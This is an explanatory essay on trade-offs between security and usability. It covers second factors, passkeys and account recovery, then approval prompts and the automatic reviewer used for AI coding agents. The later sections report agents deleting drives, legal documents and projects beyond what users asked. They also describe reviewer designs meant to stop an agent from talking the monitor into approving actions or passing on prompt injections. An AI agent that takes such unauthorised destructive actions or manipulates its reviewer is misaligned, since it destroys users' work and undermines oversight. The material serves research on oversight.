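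Nobody can be sure that a design is on the frontier, because it can be compared only with designs that people have thought of. The administrators in Palo Alto could have said in good faith that a secure network takes a long time to join. Bonneau and colleagues compared a wide range of schemes, so their evidence of a conflict is much better than one designer's opinion, but it covers only schemes that existed by 2012.

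Improving both security and usability can also cost money, which neither measure includes. When a website protects its password file better instead of demanding stronger passwords, its users are better off, but its engineers have more work. A large company can afford this more easily than a small charity, which may only have the budget to add protection by asking more of its users. The charity therefore faces a trade-off that the company can pay to avoid.

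The frontier explains how both sides can be right about different systems, but not how many systems each side is right about. PGP 5.0, compulsory password expiry and the Palo Alto network all had room to improve on both measures, but this does not show that most systems do, because researchers tend to study safeguards that people complain about. The three cases are still a good reason to ask anyone who claims that a trade-off is unavoidable which other designs they compared. Passkeys later provided a new test of whether a sign-in method could beat passwords on both security and usability. The University of Nottingham's *Tech companies need to unite and make device security easier for users* (2026) credits them with significant progress, but notes that most systems still put an undue burden on users.

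## Second factors and passkeys, 2012 to 2026

When Bonneau and colleagues compared ways of logging in to websites in 2012, no scheme beat passwords on every measure. Most websites kept passwords, and many added a second factor, which is a further proof of identity such as a code or a tap on a phone. Someone who steals the password then needs the second factor as well. Four kinds are common:

- Code by text message: the website texts a short code to the user's phone, and the user types it into the login page.
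- App code: an app on the phone shares a secret with the website, and both use it to compute a new code every 30 to 60 seconds. This works without a phone signal.
- Push approval: the website sends a request to the user's phone, and the user taps "Yes".
- Security key: the user plugs a small device into the computer or holds it against the phone.

People can type both a password and a code into a fake bank website, and the attacker's software can enter them on the real website within seconds. Push approvals can fail similarly, because the real website sends its request just when the user expects one. Security keys avoid this problem by checking the website's address before they respond.

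### Attackers stopped and users kept out

Google normally asks for extra proof only when a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well these challenges kept attackers out and how often they stopped the account's owner. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, traced over 350,000 hijacking attempts by bots that try leaked passwords, by phishers, and by attackers who had chosen a particular victim. They also sampled 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users, including some from an experiment in which Google challenged people at random on devices or networks it already recognised.

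| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed, random challenge | Users who passed, second factor switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push approval | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% | 82% |
| App code | 100% | 94% | – | – | 75% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | – | – | 67% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – | 22% | – |
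| Giving the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% | 64% | – |
| Giving the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | – | 62% | – |

These results show a trade-off between security and ease of use. The questions in the last two rows were easiest for both users and phishers, whose fake pages can ask the same questions. Push approvals stopped more attacks than text messages did, but fewer users passed them.

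People rarely had difficulty with the task itself. Of those in the random experiment who tried to respond, 93 percent correctly tapped "Yes" and 98 percent typed the right code from a text message. Most of the others gave up or looked for another method. Google (2019) reported that 38 percent of users in an experiment did not have access to their phone when challenged, and gave this as a reason not to challenge everyone at every login.

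The random experiment makes the challenges look worse than they were, because a "Skip" button appeared after five seconds and let people in anyway. The perfect score for security keys has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, because few phishers faced one. Attackers also counted as stopped if they skipped a challenge to look for an easier one, as phishers did with 45 percent of push approvals. Google kept out 92 percent of phishing attacks when the results are counted by account instead of by challenge.

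Only 48 percent of challenged logins from unfamiliar devices succeeded in the same session, but 97.3 percent of the challenged users got into their accounts within a week. For people who logged in with just a password on a familiar device, the figure was 95.8 percent. So the challenges caused many delays but probably few permanent lockouts. A delay of several days can still be serious for someone who needs a boarding pass from their email.

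### Second factors at work

Microsoft researchers studied accounts that employers and other organisations manage. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071 percent of accounts without a second factor during five months of 2022, and 0.0079 percent of accounts with one. The reduction in risk is:

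1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 ≈ 99.2 percent

Nobody could check every account, so specialists reviewed a sample of those with suspicious activity. They found 15,195 compromised accounts without a second factor and 1,525 with one, a ratio of about ten to one. The researchers estimated that these reviews had caught about 0.2 percent of all compromises among accounts without a second factor and 2.6 percent among accounts with one, which raised the ratio to about 119 to one. If the reviews had caught the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91 percent instead of 99.2 percent. The comparison is also not an experiment, and an employer that requires a second factor probably takes other precautions too.

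A second test avoids most of these problems. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with a second factor on which attackers had definitely tried a leaked password. The second factor stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. It failed in 1.66 percent of cases with text messages, 0.99 percent with app codes and 0.97 percent with push approvals. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8 percent less effective, but that figure compares failure rates. Text messages still stopped about 98.3 percent of attacks, compared with about 99 percent for the other two methods.

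This gap matters much less than whether people have a second factor at all. If all of the estimated 59,414 compromised accounts with a second factor had used text messages, moving them to an app would have saved about 41 percent, or 24,000. Adding a second factor to the unprotected accounts would have saved up to 7 million, if the 99.2 percent figure is right. An employer whose staff will accept text messages but not an app should therefore choose text messages, unless it expects targeted attacks, where Google's figures show a larger difference. The Microsoft study did not measure lockouts, so it doesn't show how much trouble these measures cause users.

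### Repeated push requests

A push approval takes less effort than a code but is also easier to approve without looking. An attacker who has the password can try to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a request to the owner's phone. Some owners eventually tap "Yes" by mistake, to stop the interruptions, or because the attacker phones them pretending to be from the IT department. Habituation makes this more likely, since nearly every earlier request came from the owner's own login.

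In Google's data, phishers got past 1 percent of push approvals. If each request in a series had the same separate 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests would be:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent

Real requests are not independent like this. After refusing ten requests, some people will realise that someone has their password, and others will be tired enough to give in. But the calculation still shows why a low failure rate per request is not reassuring when an attacker can send as many as he likes.

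The usual remedy is number matching, in which the login page displays a two-digit number that the user has to type into the phone instead of tapping "Yes". In an attack, only the attacker sees the number, so an owner who carelessly goes along with the request has to guess it, with about a 1 in 100 chance of being right. In the example, the chance of a wrong approval in 50 requests drops from 39 percent to about 0.5 percent.

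Matching the number adds a little work to every legitimate login. If it takes three extra seconds, 10,000 employees who each log in ten times a day lose about 83 hours a day in total. It is also awkward when the login page and the app are on the same phone, and it doesn't stop an attacker who reads the number to the user over the phone or displays it on a fake website. A website can also limit how many requests it sends in an hour, which adds almost no work for legitimate users.

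### How a passkey works

A passkey is a cryptographic sign-in credential that works on only one website and can replace the password entirely. Like PGP, it uses a public and a private key, but the user never has to handle them. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Maybe there’s only one passkey?*, outline the method. When Leila creates a passkey for her bank, her phone generates the two keys, sends the public one to the bank and keeps the private one, along with the bank's web address. To sign in:

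1. The bank's website sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the phone's passkey software, with the address of the site Leila is visiting.
3. The software looks for a passkey stored under that address and asks Leila to unlock it with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. It signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

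Suppose a text message takes Leila to a convincing copy of the bank's website. The copy has a different address, so the software finds no passkey for it and signs nothing, even if Leila never notices the difference. The copy can't gain anything by passing on a challenge from the real bank, because the signature also covers the address. A thief who steals the bank's login records gets only public keys, so there are no passwords to guess.

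Password managers offer some of the same protection, because many fill in a password only at the right address. But *An overview of passkeys* (2024), a personal blog post, describes a typical failure. Its author found automatic filling so unreliable that he often copied passwords by hand, and he thought he could probably be tricked into doing so on an attacker's website. Passkeys avoid this problem because they give the user nothing to copy.

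### Who uses passkeys, and how well they work

Most of the figures come from organisations that promote passkeys. The main one is the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that helped to develop the standard. Its *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* drew on a confidential survey of nine member companies. The 2026 edition covers 15 services, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*.

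| Measure | 2025 index | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a passkey | 36% | 38% |
| Sign-ins that used one | 26% | 36% |
| Success rate with passkeys | 93% | 93% |
| Success rate with other methods | 63% | 78% |
| Average time saved per sign-in | about 23 seconds | 27 seconds |

Passkeys' advantage in success rate fell from 30 to 15 percentage points in a year, entirely because the measured success rate of other methods rose. That rise may not reflect real improvement, because the two editions cover different sets of companies and the 2025 comparison included logins through a Google or Apple account. The reported times also vary. In 2025 the FIDO Alliance gave an average of 8.5 seconds for passkeys and 31.2 for other methods. In the 2026 index, passkeys were 2.8 times as fast and saved 27 seconds, which would mean roughly 15 seconds against 42 if both figures describe the same logins.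 People who use passkeys may also have newer phones and more practice with technology, which would make them faster with any method.

Surveys give higher figures for adoption. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys* (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use and reported that 75 percent of 11,000 consumers had enabled one. The stated margin of error, 0.9 percentage points, covers only sampling error. Daffalla and colleagues found that some people confuse passkeys with fingerprint or face recognition, so some of the 75 percent may have been thinking of how they unlock a banking app.

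Login records suggest more modest use of passkeys. Dashlane, which sells a password manager, examined its customers' logins from July 2025 to June 2026 and found that passkeys accounted for 28 percent of those at Google, 18 percent at PayPal, 17 percent at Amazon and 8 percent at eBay (Infosecurity Magazine, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), an independent survey of the web's 100,000 most popular sites, found passkey support on 11.3 percent of those it could scan, often only through another company's login.

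Independent user studies are fewer, but partly confirm the benefits. Munich University of Applied Sciences introduced passkeys in May 2025. A year later, Kupris and Ritterhoff (2026) reported in *Passkeys for Research and Education* that passkeys were faster and better accepted than one-time codes or traditional security keys, based on a controlled study and the university's own records. Both work at the university, so they may want the project to look successful, but they don't sell passkeys. In *Moving Beyond Passwords*, Reittinger, Glas and Pernul (2026) ran a randomised trial with 3,680 users of a healthcare platform and found that well-timed prompts to create a passkey significantly increased adoption. This suggests that low adoption is partly due to how websites offer passkeys, not only to people disliking them.

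Organisations can also save money by switching to passkeys. A website that sends millions of codes by text message pays for each one, so it can gain even if its users notice little difference. *How NHS England improved sign-in times and saved over £1m with passkeys* (Tsuno, Hutton and Dem, 2026) describes the health service's savings, though it was published on a website run by Google, which promotes passkeys.

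### An account is only as strong as its recovery route

Passkeys seem to remove most of the conflict in everyday logins, because users have less to do and are better protected. The difficulty moves to less common events, such as losing a phone. Some passkeys never leave one phone or security key, so anyone who loses that device needs a spare or another way in. Others sync through a cloud account and reappear on a new phone once its owner signs in to that account. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) notes that syncing reduces the risk of lockout but concentrates trust in the company that stores the passkeys.

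Official standards reflect this choice. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* cites the passkey vendor Corbado, which says synced passkeys can reach only the second of NIST's three assurance levels, because people can export them from the cloud. Passkeys bound to hardware can reach the third.

Websites also need a recovery procedure for people who have lost every way of logging in. Suppose Marta protects her account at an online shop with a passkey, but her email still uses an old password that has leaked from a forum. An attacker logs in to her email, tells the shop he has lost his phone, and opens the recovery link it sends. He can then add his own passkey to her account without having to attack hers.

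Here is the same situation for a million customers, with invented numbers. Each year attackers break into 3,000 accounts by password, 2,000 by email recovery and 10 by defeating a passkey. No account is broken into in more than one way.

| Ways into the account | Accounts taken over |
|---|---|
| Password, or email recovery | 5,000 |
| Passkey, or email recovery | 2,010 |
| Passkey, password, or email recovery | 5,010 |
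| Passkey only | 10 |

Replacing the password with a passkey prevents 3,000 takeovers. If the password remains as a fallback, that benefit is lost because attackers can still use it, although in practice there may be some gain, since people who rarely type a password may be less likely to type it into a fake website. After the switch, strengthening the passkey further could prevent at most ten more takeovers, while better protection for email recovery could prevent up to 2,000.

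If the shop eliminated account recovery and 2 percent of its customers lost all their devices in a year, 20,000 people would be locked out for good to prevent 2,000 takeovers. For most shops that is a bad trade-off, though a company holding people's life savings might decide differently. Protecting the email account with a passkey helps against attackers, but if that passkey was only on the lost phone, Marta can't get into her email either. Someone eventually has to decide whether she is who she says she is without relying on her devices.

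Weak account recovery is common. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) tested accounts set up with a second factor at 71 websites. At many of them, access to the account's email address was enough to bypass the second factor or switch it off.

Stricter recovery procedures lock more owners out of their accounts. Google may set several challenges in a row during recovery, and it blocks attempts from suspicious devices or networks. In Doerfler's data, about half of the people recovering an account succeeded in the same session and 93.8 percent within a week. Printed backup codes are secure in principle, and many websites recommend them for recovery, but few people can find them when they need them. They worked in only 7 percent of recovery attempts, with a margin of error of 6 points.

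### Removing someone else's passkey

Passkeys also complicate what people have to do after a break-in. Daffalla and colleagues asked 31 people to help a friend or client whose attacker had used the password once to add his own passkey. The participants had to delete that passkey, change the password and end the attacker's session. None managed all three without help, although all had degrees and seven worked at a clinic that helps victims of abuse with this kind of problem.

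Some assumed that a new password would lock the attacker out, as it often would have before passkeys. Google's security check-up did not cover passkeys, so many people finished it believing the account was safe. PayPal and LinkedIn advised users to also delete the passkey from the device that held it, which they could not do because the attacker had the device. Others deleted every passkey, including the owner's.

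This is a small laboratory study, but the scenario is realistic for someone whose partner knows their password. The study also recalls the 1999 PGP test. Passkeys hide the keys so well that people can use them for years without understanding them, but they need that understanding when something goes wrong. Better menus would help a good deal. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons examined 111 websites in 2025 and found that the steps for setting up, using and removing a passkey varied widely, so learning them on one site may not help on another.

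### Shared accounts, new phones and disabled users

People can tell someone else a password but not a passkey. This protects them from fraudsters who ask for it, but it causes problems for a couple who share one electricity account, or an assistant who books a manager's travel. Wuersching, Putz and colleagues (2023) tested passwordless logins on smartphones with 87 people and identified the lack of support for delegating accounts as a barrier to adoption. Some passkey software now lets people share a passkey with a group. A better solution is for websites to give each person a separate login with limited rights, but they have to build that feature first. Until then, many people will keep the password so that they can share it.

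Switching from an iPhone to an Android phone, or the reverse, can also leave passkeys behind in the old platform's cloud account. Users can avoid this by keeping passkeys in an independent password manager or by creating a second set on the new phone, but they must do so before giving up the old phone. In Corbado's *Passkey Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells passkey software, respondents mainly named inconsistency between platforms as the biggest unsolved problem.

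Passkeys should help many disabled users, because they remove the need to remember a password or copy a code before it expires. Someone with a tremor or poor eyesight may find a 30-second code very hard to enter in time, and number matching adds a second screen to read. But fingerprint readers and face recognition don't work for everyone, and the usual alternative is a PIN, which the user has to remember. A person who relies on a carer to log in has the same problem as people who share an account. Neither the Google nor the Microsoft study reported results for disabled users separately, so their averages could hide a much higher failure rate in this group. A website can help by offering several sign-in methods, but each one gives attackers another way in.

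## Approval prompts for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

People who sign in with push approvals tap "Yes" a few times a day, while people who work with an AI agent may have to give similar approvals hundreds of times. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. Most agents that work directly on a user's computer write software, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

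Such an agent works in a loop. Suppose Priya asks one to find out why a test of her program fails:

1. The software that runs the agent sends her request to the language model.
2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the test.
3. The software carries out the action and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model chooses the next action, and so on until it finishes the task or Priya stops it.

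A permission prompt interrupts the loop between steps 2 and 3 to show Priya the action and ask her to allow or deny it. One session may go round this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). If the agent has to ask before every command, a single task can therefore produce hundreds of prompts, and the agent does nothing while it waits for each answer.

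The number of approval prompts depends on which actions need approval. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and asks when a command needs something outside it. Users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

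Zhong and colleagues compared four products on 112 small tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. Codex needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task, Claude Code 0.9, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini 2.2. These averages are lower than they would be in everyday use because the test software selected "don't ask again" whenever it could. Gemini, which needed the most approvals, also completed the fewest tasks, 75 percent compared with at least 96 percent for the others, mainly because its rules blocked access to files outside the project folder.

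### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Users may have grown more tired of the prompts, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

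Anthropic sees the high rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. Here are two imaginary users who each see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | 970 | 960 |
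| Dangerous requests approved, out of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A careful user refuses every dangerous request and 20 harmless ones. An inattentive user refuses 30 requests for reasons unrelated to danger, perhaps because the agent is taking too long. Their approval rates are identical, although the prompts protect only the careful user.

OpenAI's figures suggest that requests worth refusing are rare. An automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot and denied 7. The reviewer makes mistakes, so 7 is not an exact count of the dangerous requests. A person who spent ten seconds on each prompt would need two hours to read all 720. If the reviewer's count is roughly right, that is about 17 minutes for each dangerous request. The time would be well spent if one of those requests would have deleted a week's work, but not if they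 were all minor.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so a general reluctance to say no cannot explain the 3 percent refusal rate for individual actions. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent intends to do, and users probably see far fewer plans than commands.

But users can reject a plan without thinking it dangerous, so the gap between 39 and 3 percent does not measure inattention. Priya, for example, might prefer a different way of fixing her test. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a dangerous request among ordinary ones and count how many people stop it, as Anthropic later did with 1,053 paid testers.

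An earlier Anthropic study of how people use agents also has two possible readings. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Users may have grown careless, or they may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, which fits the second reading. Watching the whole can be a better use of attention when the agent is writing code that the user can still change, but it doesn't help when a command deletes a folder before anyone can react.

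### Broad rules and sessions without prompts

Users can avoid prompts by setting a standing rule, which decides in advance whether an agent may take a certain kind of action, must ask first, or may never take it. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing certain commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can do almost anything a command can.

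Anthropic does not make clear what the 5 and 43 percent are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24 percent of all active users had a broad rule. Either way, the share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

About 62 percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that switches prompts off, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also mention users who approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

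These rules are workarounds much like those in the password studies, and they are not necessarily careless. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the file afterwards. The approval prompt included an option to allow the editing command in general without asking again. A user who chose it would have approved any future edit of that kind, to any file. A rule for the exact script would have been safer but useless, because the agent was unlikely to write the same script again. Users who want fewer interruptions have a good reason to choose the broad rule.

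The settings data are better evidence of behaviour than interviews or diaries, because they do not depend on what people remember or admit. But nobody outside the companies can check them, and both companies published them while promoting an automatic reviewer to replace prompts.

Employers are dropping approvals too. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49 percent said they could see and audit every agent action, so many of the others could not reliably check the actions that no one had approved. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told the site that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do.

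### 290 public reports

Approval rates do not show how often prompts fail to prevent harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults, 31 on social media, 25 on product forums, 18 on blogs and 11 in a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

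In 158 of the reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone. In the worst cases, one agent wiped an entire drive and another destroyed 110 legal documents. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved at least some permanent loss.

The researchers read 100 reports themselves to work out categories for the causes. They then had an AI agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own for the first 100, and reviewed the rest by hand. One report could have several causes:

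| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The language model chose a wrong or unauthorised action | 168 |
| The software around the model had safeguards that failed or did not fit the work | 218 |
| The user's review of actions failed or did not take place | 105 |
| – Actions ran with automatic approval | 80 |
| – The prompt did not give enough information | 31 |

User review therefore played a part in 36 percent of the reports. The last two rows add up to 111, so at least six reports appear in both.

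Zhong and colleagues think people turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. One user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

The 31 reports about uninformative prompts point to a different problem, which users would not solve by paying more attention. A prompt usually shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. Android's permission lists had a similar fault, since many users misunderstood them even though they were accurate.

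Some reports concern the prompt window itself. In one, the window scrolled past the agent's explanation before the user could read it. In another, the notification sent to a user away from the screen left out the command that needed approval. In a third, a keyboard shortcut approved the action and also sent the agent whatever half-typed message was in the text box. Ordinary usability testing could find all of these problems.

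Approval fatigue also led someone working with Claude Code to repeatedly approve the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. They noticed only later, and a log of these approvals would have looked normal.

In the 80 reports with automatic approval, nobody checked the actions that caused the damage. This doesn't establish that prompts would have prevented it, because a tired user might have approved the same actions by hand.

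The reports also come from people who chose to publish them. People rarely file a bug report when a prompt stops a deletion, so successes are mostly missing. Silent leaks are probably missing too, because the victims do not know about them. Products whose users report faults publicly on GitHub will appear more often than others, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

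The study is good evidence about the ways approvals fail, but it cannot show how often they fail. About 28 percent of the reports involved automatic approval, and Anthropic says 25 percent of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. The similarity between these figures doesn't show that switching off prompts adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and a report is not the same thing as a session. The study led the researchers to build a file system that can undo an agent's changes.

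### Too many prompts or too little control

Researchers have proposed many other ways for users to control an agent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 such systems from 2024 to 2026. Twelve of them tried to save users effort, usually by letting them write rules in plain language or predicting what they would allow. Eleven stated the rules in a precise formal language, and 12 enforced them predictably instead of leaving the decision to another language model, but no system did all three.

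Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. This is a serious omission because people often learn what an agent needs only after working with it for a while.

In May and June 2026 Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. These were better at letting users change permissions over time, but they mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little explanation or control.

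ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. But its agent mode, which controls a web browser, had no such settings and could open a Gmail account without the approval that chat mode required.

With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and a technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. A user who had chosen that setting would expect to be asked, though there may have been a sensible reason to skip the prompt, since a draft does little harm until someone sends it. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely. In Claude Cowork, users could not take back a session's access to a folder once they had granted it, though new sessions started without that access.

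Michael and Roesner argue that prompts can give users the appearance of control while their actual control shrinks. Their examples support this, but they tested only two companies' products and could not see the code. The products also change quickly, so some of the faults they found may already be gone.

### Human oversight in European law

For AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 14, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The article mentions suitable interface tools, so the law covers the approval prompt itself.

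Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Ordinary programming is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the duty would not normally cover Priya's coding agent, though it could cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

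The EU AI Act addresses the risk that a person overseeing a system is present but not paying attention. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies people by biometric data such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

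A second person helps less than one might expect if both are inattentive. Suppose each of them misses 80 percent of false matches. If they work independently, both will miss 64 percent:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If the second person simply copies the first, they will still miss 80 percent.

The formula from the first section, *s* × *u*, roughly estimates the share of harmful actions that approval prompts stop. Here *s* is the share of harmful actions that a careful reader could recognise from the prompt, and *u* is the share of prompts that people read carefully. To use invented numbers, if *s* is 60 percent and *u* is 20 percent, the prompts stop 12 percent of harmful actions. Making the prompts perfectly clear would raise this only to 20 percent if people read no more of them than before, while getting people to read every prompt carefully would raise it to 60 percent. If the user has switched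 on automatic approval, *u* is zero and the prompts stop no harmful actions.

Zhong and colleagues applied a similar standard in a test with commands that had hidden destructive effects. Codex asked the user for permission to run such commands outside its sandbox. The researchers did not count this as preventing harm, because the prompt showed only the command, so the user could not see the danger.

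An approval given without thought can still have some value, because the prompt gives the user a chance to stop the agent and the approval records who allowed the action. But the record can also make the user look responsible for a risk the prompt did not show. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that the organisation that switches on an agent is responsible for what it does, which makes it harder for an employer to blame whoever clicked "approve".

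Article 14 may not deal well with the number of approvals. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The company that sells a recruitment agent can write clear prompts and warnings about over-reliance, but the employer decides how much time its staff have to read them. A recruiter who has to approve 300 decisions in a four-hour afternoon has 48 seconds for each applicant, however well the provider designed the screen.

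## Automatic review in place of approval prompts, 2026

If people approve nearly every prompt, a company can give the decision to an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one on 24 March 2026, at first as a trial for Team plan customers. Anthropic meant it mainly for people who had switched prompts off, and at launch still recommended using it in isolated environments.

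### How auto mode decides

Suppose Priya asks her agent to clean up her old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same program. The agent finds some on her laptop and others on a server that her colleagues also use. In the March version, as Anthropic describes it, each action went through these steps:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening a file, run immediately. So do actions that one of Priya's narrow standing rules allows. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
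2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because Priya can look them over later and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
3. Any other action, such as a command or a web request, goes to a quick check, in which a model answers only yes or no. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
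5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking Priya.

Here the reviewer should block the deletion of branches on the server. Priya may have meant only the ones on her laptop, and a mistake could destroy her colleagues' work.

The reviewer sees Priya's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the results because they may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads. The reviewer therefore cannot tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

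Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured the false negative rate on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

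| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent is nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent would be 3.4 cases, which is impossible in a single run, and Anthropic does not explain it. All 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also be worse at catching.

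To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, or 0.2 percent. That share is an assumption.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 20 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

The second check removes about 808 false alarms and lets about two more dangerous actions through. It also delays the return of approval prompts. If the reviewer blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and Priya would be answering prompts again. At 0.4 percent, it would reach the limit after about 5,000.

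The number of dangerous actions that get through depends just as much on how many the agent attempts. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 10,000 actions in the company's snapshot of its own work. If 200 of the 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would miss 34 of them at the same error rate. The user's instructions can greatly change how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested how often agents overreach on harmless tasks. Removing a declaration of consent from otherwise matching scenarios raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0 to 17.1 percent.

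In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks to have a proposed change "cleaned up" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

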